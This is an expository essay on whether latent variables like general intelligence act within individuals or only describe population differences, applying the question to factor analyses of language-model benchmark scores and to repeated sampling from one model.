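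The last three rows of the table come from factor models of the average correlation matrices. A general factor appeared in the average within-person structure, and it coincided with working memory. With trends removed, the working memory tasks shared little variance, with loadings of only .16 to .44 on their own ability, and perceptual speed had no positive relation to the general factor. An average matrix can also hide differences between people whose correlations have opposite signs.

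Whether to remove a trend depends on the question. A researcher should remove it to find out whether a good day on one task is also a good day on another, but doing so discards the evidence about whether improvement on different tasks goes together. The same choice arises with scores from successive checkpoints of a training run. Removing a trend also removes slow changes other than practice, so it would largely erase the effect of a month-long slump in mood. It makes the averages more stable but doesn't ensure that the correlations stay constant, so it isn't enough on its own to make scores stationary.

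### Predicting a person's day

Schmiedek and colleagues then tested whether the between-person structure could help predict daily performance. For each participant, day and task, they predicted the score from the same person's scores on the other eight tasks that day. They calculated the regression coefficients in three ways, using the participant's own correlations across days, the average within-person correlations, or the between-person correlations.

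A participant's own coefficients predicted best and the between-person coefficients worst. After trends were removed, the between-person coefficients did no better on almost all the tasks than always predicting the participant's average, and sometimes did worse. Within-person coefficients also predicted differences between people poorly. The comparison somewhat favours a participant's own coefficients, because they came from the same days they predicted, but this advantage cannot explain why the between-person coefficients failed to beat the average.

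People with good working memory usually have good episodic memory, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting how one of them will do on an episodic memory task after a better day than usual on a working memory task.

### How far the findings can be trusted

The tasks may have come to measure something else as participants practised them. Before the daily sessions, the working memory factor correlated between .82 and .96 with reasoning on an established paper-and-pencil intelligence test, depending on the presentation time. Afterwards, the correlations were between .50 and .68. For perceptual speed, the correlation with the same ability on the paper test fell from .58 to .28. If this change explained the results, the daily structures should be intermediate between the between-person structures before and after practice, but for most participants they were not. On average, the daily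 structures diverged even more from the between-person structure after practice than from the one before, by 9.77 with the original scores and 14.08 with trends removed.

Measurement error is harder to dismiss, because it pulls correlations towards zero and a person's daily departures from their own average may contain proportionally more of it than the differences between people do. An earlier COGITO report found that scores differed across days by more than the variation within a single session would explain. Vaughan and Birney (2023), in *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise*, cite other work on complex cognitive tasks in which the median ratio of within-person to between-person variability was 0.54. So some of the daily variation is real, but error could still have weakened the correlations that COGITO found within people.

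A reanalysis by an overlapping team suggests a less complete separation between the levels. In *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020) looked for combinations of the nine tasks that varied mainly between people, mainly within them, or about equally at both levels. They scored each combination from 1 (only between) to −1 (only within). After they removed trends, three of the nine combinations scored close to 0, and they judged the data to be roughly half ergodic. The combination that resembled the general factor scored highest, at 0.314, meaning that about 66 per cent of its variance came from the between-person matrix and the rest from the within-person matrix. The lowest-scoring combination (−0.542) mainly contrasted speed on the number task with speed on the other two, so participants who were unusually fast with numbers on a given day tended to be slower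 with letters and objects. The analysis used the average within-person matrix, so it does not show that any particular participant was half ergodic.

No study seems to have replicated COGITO on a comparable scale. Gomes and colleagues had earlier given one 23-year-old, a co-author, nine intelligence tests on 90 occasions. They expected three distinct abilities under a general factor but found only the general factor. One case cannot show what is typical, and COGITO's participants differed so much from one another that this result would not be surprising in one of them.

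More recent work has mostly developed methods or drawn on other areas of psychology. Vaughan and Birney piloted repeated testing in people's everyday lives, but reported only initial findings. *Toward a Psychology of Individuals* (Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen, 2025) proposes an index for judging whether a population structure is likely to hold for individuals. The 2023 review *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes Fisher and colleagues' analysis of six samples, in which fear and avoidance were always positively correlated between people but sometimes uncorrelated, and occasionally negatively correlated, within people. These findings make COGITO's result less surprising, but they don't test it.

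COGITO's sample and tasks also limit how widely its numbers apply. The participants were all young adults, two-thirds of them university students, who were willing to come to a laboratory for half a year. Typical reasoning problems don't work well when repeated 100 times, so the researchers relied on working memory tasks, which are closely related to reasoning. The structures could differ for older people, other abilities or a longer period.

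A weak general factor in daily scores also does not rule out that intelligence helps produce a person's answers. An ability that stayed constant for six months could contribute to every answer without producing correlated changes from day to day, as expected of a locally irrelevant construct.

Finally, Schmiedek and colleagues did not intervene on the participants' abilities. If someone's working memory and episodic memory are both good on the same day, better working memory may have helped with the recall tasks, or a good night's sleep may have helped with both. The daily correlation is compatible with either explanation. Schmiedek and colleagues also suggest that people might save their effort for the tasks they like on stressful days, but they did not record motivation for each task.

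## Whether a cause of score differences must act inside individuals

The COGITO data leave open whether intelligence helps to produce any one person's answers. But Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that, as a matter of logic, if differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores, then intelligence must also be a cause within individuals. Denny Borsboom, first author of the 2003 article Weinberger was criticising, replied the same year.

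### From populations to individuals

Weinberger's argument uses Pearl's account of causation, in which X causes Y if setting X to a different value would change Y or its probability. As Borsboom (2015) summarises the argument in *What is causal about individual differences?*, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one subpopulation, so there must be at least one individual whose scores would change if the variable were changed.

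It is plausible that a cause of score differences must act inside individuals, because a change in an average comes from changes in individual scores. Suppose raising θ by one unit in each of 100 language models would raise their average score by 5 points. Those 5 points are the mean of the changes in the 100 models' scores, so at least one model's score would have to rise.

This reasoning does not identify which models gained. If 100 models gain 5 points on average, all 100 might gain 5 points, or 50 might gain 20 while the other 50 lose 10. So even if the argument is sound, it does not establish that θ helped model A answer the question about the pencils. Borsboom thinks Weinberger is committed to a stronger conclusion, that John's scores would change as the factor model predicts if someone changed John's intelligence. Only locally homogeneous constructs could then be causes. But this stronger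 conclusion requires the effect to follow the same factor model in everyone, which an average effect cannot establish.

Borsboom also doubts the step to single persons, because the unit in a psychometric model can be a subpopulation, as in Holland's repeated sampling reading. The division then stops at groups and does not reach individuals. The argument also depends on Pearl's framework, as Weinberger acknowledges. Under Mill's conditions, or a theory on which causes only make their effects more probable, it is easier to describe a cause of differences between people without claiming anything about what happens within them.

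### Relative and intrinsic attributes

In his main reply, Borsboom accepts Pearl's framework and considers what it means to set a latent variable to a value. Smoking is an intrinsic attribute, meaning that whether John smokes depends only on John. He could still be a smoker if he were the last person on Earth. An experimenter therefore has to change something about John to change whether he smokes.

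Borsboom argues that a position on a latent variable is a relative attribute. If researchers scale general intelligence, g, as a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, saying that John's g is 1 means only that 84 per cent of the population is below him. Nobody could check this by scanning his brain or measuring the speed of his nerve fibres.

There are therefore two ways to carry out do(g_John = 0). An experimenter could lower John's intelligence by one unit, or leave him alone and change the rest of the population so that its average, µ, rises from 0 to 1 while its standard deviation, σ, stays at 1. In the second case, John's new position is (1 − µ)/σ = 0. The second method works only if researchers also express his test scores relative to the population. On a test with a loading of 0.8, his expected standardised score then falls from 0.8 to 0, as the factor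 model predicts, although he would answer every item as before.

Borsboom compares this to a cycling race. Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he would not have worn it if he had finished second. But he could have finished second either because he cycled more slowly or because someone else cycled faster.

The comparison works because the organisers award the jersey by position. Language models can also gain and lose things because of their rank. If a company always buys the model at the top of a leaderboard, A loses the contract when a rival releases a better model, even though nobody has changed A's weights. But A would give the same answer about the pencils whatever other models existed.

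There seem to be grounds for rejecting Borsboom's second operation as an intervention, though he says it is not clear to him what they could be. He suggests that an experimenter could raise µ by raising other people's g. But their test scores would rise in response only if g were a cause within those people, which is Weinberger's conclusion. The experimenter can avoid relying on this conclusion by changing who belongs to the population, for example by replacing low scorers with high scorers. But an intervention meant to reveal the effect of g should change scores only through g, and this one lowers John's standardised scores directly, by raising the average that researchers compare them with.

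Borsboom claims only that logic does not force someone who treats a latent variable as a cause to place it inside individuals. He does not find the reading he defends "desirable, plausible, or sensible", and he writes that the search for genes for intelligence hardly makes sense if it concerns only differences between people.

In 2024, Borsboom and Haslbeck took a position between the two. Citing Weinberger, they accept that some process inside individuals must connect genetic differences to differences in IQ scores. It might involve brain volume, the brain's capacity to change, or many processes at once, and the theory of general intelligence (g) doesn't depend on which. This seems right, and it doesn't require g itself to be a step in that process.

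### Accuracy and index values

Suppose that model A answers 90 of 100 fixed problems correctly, in a collection of models with an average score of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, so its standardised score is 1. If developers then release stronger models and the average rises to 90 with the same standard deviation, A's standardised score falls to 0, as John's did. Its accuracy is still 90 per cent, because accuracy on fixed items depends only on A, its prompt and its decoding rule.

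The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. OpenAI's model o1 stood at 142.3 in one edition and at 142.7 in a later one. This looks like a case of Borsboom's second operation, but the index has a different anchor. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

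1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the benchmark results, then converts the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150. The conversion does not use the collection's average, so adding a hundred stronger models would not by itself lower o1's score.

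A value of 142.3 places o1 61.5 per cent of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and a value of 142.7 places it 63.5 per cent of the way. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's value may shift slightly when new results arrive for other models, because Epoch fits all the data together. For example, new results might change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark that o1 took, which would change the estimate of o1's capability. The rise of 0.4 points could have come from such a shift or from new results for o1 itself. Either way, the rise is a change in an estimate, whereas in Borsboom's example John's actual position changes, and would change even if researchers had always known it exactly.

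| | Someone makes A more capable | Stronger models join the collection |
|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy on fixed items | Rises | Stays the same |
| A's distance from the average, in standard deviations | Rises | Falls |
| A's value on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises, unless A is one of the two anchors | May shift slightly when Epoch refits the index |

A relative scale can describe an intrinsic attribute. Index values are relative to the two anchors, so if GPT-5 had been more capable, o1 would have a lower value without answering anything differently. The Celsius scale also has two reference points, the freezing and boiling points of water, and heating water still changes something about the water itself.

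Borsboom would reply that physicists can define temperature independently of differences between objects, whereas a latent variable model contains nothing beyond differences between people. He claims that nobody could determine John's position, even in principle, without comparing him to others. This seems too strong. Before converting its scale, Epoch requires the benchmark difficulties to sum to zero, so a model at 0 has a capability equal to their average difficulty. Once researchers know the difficulties and slopes, they can also estimate a new model's position from its own scores. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, Epoch expects a model at 140 on the converted scale to score 25 per cent and one at 150 to score 72 per cent.

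Whether θ can be intrinsic to an examinee depends partly on local homogeneity, the assumption that the item response curve gives each examinee's own probability of a right answer. In the Rasch model, θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If this assumption holds, the difference is a fact about one examinee and one item. If the odds describe only a group of examinees, θ is still a position in a population.

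### The descriptive view

Weinberger and Borsboom both discuss what follows if a latent variable is a cause. Jonas and Markon (2016), in *A Descriptivist Approach to Trait Conceptualization and Inference*, argue that researchers can treat latent variables as compact summaries of data. They think researchers often make the mistake of using latent variable models to settle questions about causes. In their view, researchers should choose the summary that represents the data with the least information.

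For example, a table of 100 language models' scores on 10 benchmarks contains 1,000 numbers. A one-factor summary replaces them with 100 positions, 10 loadings and 10 averages, plus a record of how far each score departs from the summary. If the departures are small, recording the scores this way takes much less information than the table, whether or not anything inside the models corresponds to θ.

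Van Bork and colleagues give three arguments for a causal reading when researchers use a factor to measure something.

- **Explanation.** In 2014 Caspi and colleagues found a general factor behind ten common mental disorders and called it p. If p is only shared variance, the finding is that the disorders share variance. If p is a common cause, it explains why the same people often have several disorders, and researchers can try to identify it.
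- **The focus on shared variance.** Someone may eat vegetables because they have a big garden and avoid sugar because their parents are strict. Both habits count towards healthy eating, even though they have separate causes. A factor model would set aside whatever the habits do not share, which makes sense only if the aim is to measure a common cause.
- **Local independence.** A common cause explains why scores should be unrelated among examinees with the same θ. A mere summary need not have this property. Principal component analysis, another way of reducing many variables to a few, does not require it.

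The first argument shows why a causal hypothesis would be more useful than a summary, but that does not make it more likely to be true. The other two are good reasons to ask why someone who wants only a summary would choose a factor model. One possible answer, based on Jonas and Markon's criterion, is that the factor model may be the shortest description even without a common cause, because if the departures from the factor are unrelated to one another, no extra numbers are needed to describe the relationships among them.

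The two sides also disagree less than they first appear to. Van Bork and colleagues accept that a researcher can use the general factor to predict success at school without believing that general intelligence exists, and that interpreting a model causally does not make that interpretation correct.

### Which disagreements experiments can settle

Experiments can test whether a common cause exists. One alternative to a common cause is the mutualism model, in which abilities such as memory and language skills help each other develop. According to *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014), if this model is correct, g would be an index with no causal role, and looking for it in the brain would be useless.

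Mutualism and a common cause can fit the same correlations, but they imply different effects of interventions. If abilities influence each other directly, improving one should improve others, but if they are related only through a common cause, changing only one should leave the others unchanged. Protzko (2016) argues that researchers can use cognitive training to test the structure of human ability, because the training targets a specific component such as working memory.

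With a language model, researchers could train a copy of A on arithmetic alone and then test its reading. If its reading improved, the cause might be better arithmetic itself, or the training might have strengthened something that both abilities use. Researchers can also change A's internal activations directly, though they would still need statistical tests to determine whether the effects pass through the general factor.

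Suppose strengthening one component of A raised its scores on three benchmarks by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, in proportion to the benchmarks' loadings. This would be good evidence for a common cause inside A. A would also be the kind of individual Weinberger's argument requires, provided that θ referred to that component. If no such component turned up in A, one might still exist in other models. Repeated failures to find one across many models would count against a common cause, but they would not make a one-factor summary of the models' scores any less accurate.

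Evidence about processes can also support a measurement model indirectly. Borsboom and Haslbeck describe the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. If people decide in this way and differ in the parameters of the process, an item response model will describe their right and wrong answers. Answers that fit an item response model do not show that people decide in this way, because other processes could produce answers that fit the same model.

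Researchers cannot determine by experimenting on A whether θ should mean a component of A or A's position among other models. Borsboom could accept that the component gives A its position and still point out that the position changes when other models are added. Jonas and Markon could accept the component as a discovery about A and continue to use the factor as a summary. Researchers have to choose a meaning and state it. Anyone who claims that general capability helped to produce A's answer about the pencils needs θ to mean a component of A, because that claim is about A alone.

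## General factors in the scores of many language models

Since 2023, researchers have applied factor analysis to tables in which each row is a language model and each column is a test.

### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Their analysis produced three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text). Together the factors explained 82 per cent of the variance, but the three-factor model fitted poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave similar factors.

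Burnell and colleagues also looked at instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Across the 29 models, it correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modelling. They concluded that a change to a model might improve one ability and impair another. Their factor scores allow a closer check, because the collection includes four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and instruction-tuned models of the same sizes, called InstructGPT, with two tuned versions at the largest size.

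| Parameters | Reasoning, GPT-3 | Reasoning, InstructGPT | Language modelling, GPT-3 | Language modelling, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | −0.57 | −0.54 | −0.51 | −4.00 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −1.65 |
| 13 billion | −0.44 | −0.49 | 0.10 | −0.99 |
| 175 billion | −0.02 | 3.11 and 3.58 | 0.13 | 0.45 and 0.47 |

At the three smaller sizes, the tuned models were much worse at language modelling and about the same at reasoning. At the largest size, they were far better at reasoning and slightly better at language modelling. No size shows a clear gain in reasoning together with a loss in language modelling, although the correlations across all 29 models suggest that trade-off. The matched models may differ in more than their tuning, so this comparison is not an experiment either, but it is better evidence of what tuning does to a given model than the correlations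 are.

In a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a different structure. They analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, downloaded in March 2024 for the journal version. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. They expected four abilities under a general factor, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but that model implied negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one or two factors also fitted poorly. They settled on a model with a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed the residuals of three pairs of tests to correlate. This model fitted acceptably, and the general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in typical human samples.

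Ilić and Gignac chose this structure after seeing the data, so it needs testing on other models. Nine of the 12 tests came from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, and a shared format can raise correlations. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (weights) in a model. We would expect this if size improved every score, but larger models may also have had more or better training data, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of size.

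Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent.

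Percentages of variance explained in principal component analysis and factor analysis are not directly comparable, because a principal component also includes measurement error and effects specific to one test. If p tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains r + (1 − r)/p of the variance. For five tests that correlate at 0.5, this is 60 per cent, whereas a common factor would explain 50 per cent.

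### Epoch's scale and the studies of 2026

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The earlier studies tested how many factors were needed to explain the scores. Ho and colleagues instead assumed that one number describes a model's capability, and they acknowledge that this is not strictly true.

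The assumption predicted scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variance. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. Their results support using a model's known scores to predict its missing ones, but not any claim about what produces the scores.

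Most studies from 2026 also find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyse well-known general benchmarks, *AGC-Bench* (2026) analyses creative tasks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) analyses cybersecurity tasks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
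|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | One-factor extraction | 81.5% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | Principal components | 95.25% |

The two highest percentages come from the two smallest collections. With only ten models, one very weak or very strong model can make the scores on all the tasks appear to rise and fall together. Even in the collection with 90 per cent, some pairs of abilities are not closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* adds a harder knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, and reports a correlation of only 0.04 between it and a programming test, although some of the correlations in that comparison rest on as few as five models.

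*AGC-Bench* checks whether its creativity factor is just general capability by removing whatever each creativity score shares with a test of letter-string analogies. The factor remains, but this is limited evidence that it is distinct from general capability, because the analogy test may capture only part of the latter. If the test had a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, controlling for the test would leave 36 per cent of that factor's variance (1 − 0.8²), which could still make the creativity scores correlate.

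Some results suggest more dimensions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance, but a standard test supports up to three factors. *JE-IRT* (2025) represents each of 112 models as a point in a space with many dimensions, positioned to predict the model's answers to individual questions. The points spread fairly evenly over many dimensions, which the paper presents as evidence that capabilities do not reduce to a few. But the points occupied more dimensions when the researchers made more available, so the number partly reflects their method. The result also describes the spread of the fitted points, which can differ from the spread of the models' scores.

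Together, these studies are good evidence against what *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption behind many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. They are much weaker evidence that the general factor has a single cause, because a general factor can also appear or disappear depending on which models are included.

### What population the models form

Researchers who study human intelligence can define a population, such as the adults of one country, and draw a sample from it. No comparable definition exists for language models, whose population could be all released models, every saved set of weights, or every model that someone could have trained. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, questions whether language models form a population in the usual sense.

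One problem he raises is survivorship, since developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Such selection can weaken a general factor as well as strengthen it. Suppose arithmetic and reading ability are unrelated among all the models developers train, and half the models are good at each. If developers discard every model that is bad at both, the remaining models divide equally into those good at both, those good only at arithmetic, and those good only at reading. The two abilities then correlate at −0.5 among the released models.

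Change over time has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rises each year by about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Suppose that, among models released in the same year, scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1, and that the average score on both rises by 1 each year. In a collection with equal numbers of models from five successive years, the differences between yearly averages add 2 to the variance of each benchmark, so the benchmarks correlate at 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. Practice had the same effect on the daily scores in the COGITO study. Burnell and colleagues' models date from 2020 to early 2023, so change over time may account for part of the correlations they found.

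The population also depends on who puts models on a leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac's study and Kearns's both used the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the public submitted openly available models for testing. Kearns used its second version, which held 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025. Anyone could fine-tune an open base model (train it a little further) and submit the result, so a popular base model could appear many times under different names. Commercial models with secret weights were not included.

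If only some models have learned from a large collection of mathematics and code, those models may do better on both subjects, which would make scores on the two correlate across models. Text that every model has learned from can't explain why their scores differ. Models can also be related through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Because the new model may take on the older one's strengths and mistakes, even models from rival companies can be closely related.

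### Related models and the effective sample size

The loss of information from having related models in a collection can be large. Suppose that a collection consists of equal-sized groups of m related models, that on every test the scores of two models in the same group correlate at ρ, and that scores are normally distributed. If there are many groups, then n models estimate the correlation between two tests about as precisely as

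n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

unrelated models would. For example, 600 models might consist of 30 base models with 20 fine-tuned versions of each. If ρ is 0.9, they are worth about 37 unrelated models. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 104.

This makes a large difference to the uncertainty. For a correlation of 0.5 between two tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.56 with 600 unrelated models, but about 0.21 to 0.71 with 37. The dependence also affects parallel analysis, which several of these studies use to decide how many factors to keep. It compares the variance that each component captures with the variance that components capture in random data of the same size, in which all the models are unrelated. A very strong first factor would probably remain after a correction for this, but a small fourth or fifth factor might not.

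The correlation can change when the sample includes more models from some groups than from others. If 400 of the 600 models were versions of one base model, the correlation would depend heavily on how fine-tuning changed that base model. The same correlation might not hold among models trained from scratch.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and used a clustering algorithm to remove near-duplicates. They then removed any model that had the same number of parameters as another and a name within 20 single-character edits of the other's name, which left the 591. The results barely changed when they used larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so these near-duplicates were not responsible for the general factor. But names don't reliably show which models are related. Two versions of the same base model can have completely different names, and any two names of 20 characters or fewer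 are within 20 edits of each other, even if the models are unrelated.

*AGC-Bench* tests the factor's stability by repeatedly extracting it from a random 60 of its 83 models. Each draw will still include models from most sizable model families, so this does not show whether the factor depends on one of them. Leaving out one whole family at a time would be a better test. Burnell and colleagues' collection would suit this test, since 17 of their 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

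### How scale can produce a general factor

Differences in scale could produce a general factor even if a collection contained no copies. Training compute is the total amount of calculation in a training run. Ruan and colleagues estimate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For the models in one family, they propose

s = t log C + v

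Here s is a list of the model's capabilities, t is how quickly each capability grows with compute in that family, and v is a list of constants for the family.

Suppose that the models in a family differ only in training compute, and that each tenfold increase in compute raises three capabilities by 2, 1 and 0.5 points. The three capabilities then correlate perfectly across the family, and a single factor explains every difference between the models, even though the capabilities need not share a mechanism. The number of factors therefore depends partly on how many ways developers have made models differ, and is not a count of the abilities inside each model.

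The evidence for the equation is strong within model families. Ruan and colleagues found that log compute accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in the first component in each family with a consistent training method. Because the developers chose the amount of compute, these comparisons come fairly close to an experiment. They support the claim that, in these families, setting C higher before training produces a model with a higher general score. They don't separate the effects of more parameters and more data. As evidence on parameters, Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment by Anil and colleagues, who trained Google's PaLM 2 at four sizes and found that scores on 27 benchmarks generally rose with size, though not always in a straight line.

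These are causal claims about training runs. N, D and C are fixed in a finished model, as θ is, so they can't explain why model A solved the pencil problem but failed a harder one. Compute helped to produce A's weights, which helped to produce both answers, but the general factor doesn't show whether extra compute strengthened one component that A uses for every task or many separate ones.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

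Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size. He analysed 4,395 models from the leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language tasks. To separate size from capability, he proposed the structured capabilities model, which has two steps:

f = w log n + ε

x = Lf + e

In the first step, a model's capabilities f depend on its number of parameters n. The weights w give the effect of size on each capability, and ε is the part of each capability that size does not predict. In the second step, the scores x depend on the capabilities, through the loadings L, and on an error e for each task. An ordinary factor model has only the second step.

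He used five factors and compared versions with and without size, fitting each to both raw and transformed scores. Multiple-choice scores do not rise in a straight line with capability, because they start at the level of guessing and flatten out near 100 per cent. The transformation allows for this. The RMSEA in the table measures misfit, so lower values are better.

| Scores | Size included | Shares of the common variance for the largest factors | RMSEA |
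|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% and 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37% and 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36% and 14% | 0.068 |

Kearns's results do not support his conclusion that including model size reveals the dominant factor to be illusory. That factor, which has 72 per cent of the common variance, disappears when he transforms the scores, before he includes size. Including size then changes almost nothing about the factors. His models of the transformed scores might also still contain a general factor at a higher level, because he lets the factors correlate and the three largest all rise with size.

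Kearns also tested the role of size more directly, by predicting each score from the number of parameters alone and examining what was left over. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the share of the variance explained by the first component fell from about 62 to 49 per cent. Size therefore accounts for some of the general factor in this collection, but a substantial factor remains. Scale as a whole could account for more, because he did not include the amount of training data, which may differ greatly between models with the same number of parameters.

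Including size did improve the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity, but other measures of fit became slightly worse. The improvement shows that knowing a language model's size helps to describe its scores, which one would also expect if the general factor were real and larger models had more of it.

Kearns also compared his model with Ruan and colleagues' method at predicting scores on a task he had left out. He used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on that task to learn how it related to the capabilities, then predicted the highest 20 per cent. Over the 19 tasks, the average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for the number of parameters alone. His model did better than theirs on 12 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of the total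 advantage came from a single task about sequences of events. His model also had access to the number of parameters, which his version of their method did not use. The comparison with the number of parameters alone is more informative, because the much larger error shows that scores on other tasks contain useful information that the number of parameters lacks.

Kearns writes that his model is purely observational and gives no rigorous basis for causal claims. The same is true of the factors in the other studies. Ruan and colleagues' comparisons within model families support a causal claim about compute, but not about the component they call general capability. Kearns suggests that later studies could intervene on the internal circuits linked to a model's capabilities.

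## Repeated answers from one model

Borsboom and colleagues called local homogeneity untestable in people because a test would need "intermediate brainwashing". The idea comes from a thought experiment in a 1968 textbook by the psychometricians Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks again. After many rounds, the share of favourable answers gives the probability that Mr Brown himself answers favourably.

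A language model needs no brainwashing between tries, because it has no memory of an earlier conversation unless someone adds that conversation to the prompt. But its tries must still be independent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that a commercial provider could break this condition by storing answers or by changing its servers during a study. If a server returned a stored answer to a repeated question, the model would look more consistent than it is.

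### Splitting the variance on one item

Suppose that many models have the same θ, which researchers have estimated from other items, and that 70 per cent of their answers to one item are right. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Let p be a single model's probability of success and p̄ the average of p across the models. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

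The average of p(1 − p) is the within-model part, which reflects how much each model's answers vary from try to try. The variance of p is the between-model part, which is zero under local homogeneity.

| Models with the same θ | Within-model part | Between-model part | Chance that a model's two answers are both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model succeeds 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 70% of models always succeed and 30% never do | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
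| Half succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 50% of the time | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

The three cases look the same with one answer per model, but two answers per model are enough to separate them. A model with success probability p gets two independent answers right with probability p², so across all the models, the chance that both are right is the average of p². The covariance of the two answers is this average minus p̄², which equals the variance of p. In the last row, the covariance is 0.53 − 0.49 = 0.04.

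A small study would struggle to detect a covariance of 0.04. With two answers from each of 100 models, the standard error is about 0.021 if the true covariance is zero, so an estimate of 0.04 would be borderline evidence. Ten answers per model give 45 pairs per model, and the standard error falls to about 0.003.

Matching the models on θ is harder because θ is an estimate. In the Rasch model, p changes by about 0.21 per unit of θ when the success rate is near 70 per cent. If the models' true values of θ had a standard deviation of 0.3, the between-model part of the variance would be about (0.21 × 0.3)² = 0.004 even under local homogeneity. For that part to reach 0.04, the standard deviation would have to be almost 1, and models that far apart would hardly count as matched.

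A clearly positive covariance on one item would refute local homogeneity for the measurement model in use, but local homogeneity might still hold under a different measurement model. For example, the language models that succeed 90 per cent of the time might be better at arithmetic, in which case they would no longer count as equal to the others under a measurement model with a separate latent variable for arithmetic. A covariance near zero would support local homogeneity only for that item at that level of θ, so researchers would need to repeat the test on many items and levels.

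### What counts as a repetition

The split between right and wrong answers depends on the decoding rule, and especially on the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose a model answers with a single token and, at temperature 1, gives the right token a probability of .70 and one wrong token .30. At temperature 0.3, the probability of the right token rises to .94, and at temperature zero the model always picks it. If the two probabilities were swapped, the model would be right about 6 per cent of the time at temperature 0.3 and never at temperature zero.

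At temperature zero, each model's probability p of solving an item is either 0 or 1, apart from the effects of hardware and low-level software that *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) describes. If some of the matched models solve an item and others fail it, all the variance is between models, so local homogeneity necessarily fails.

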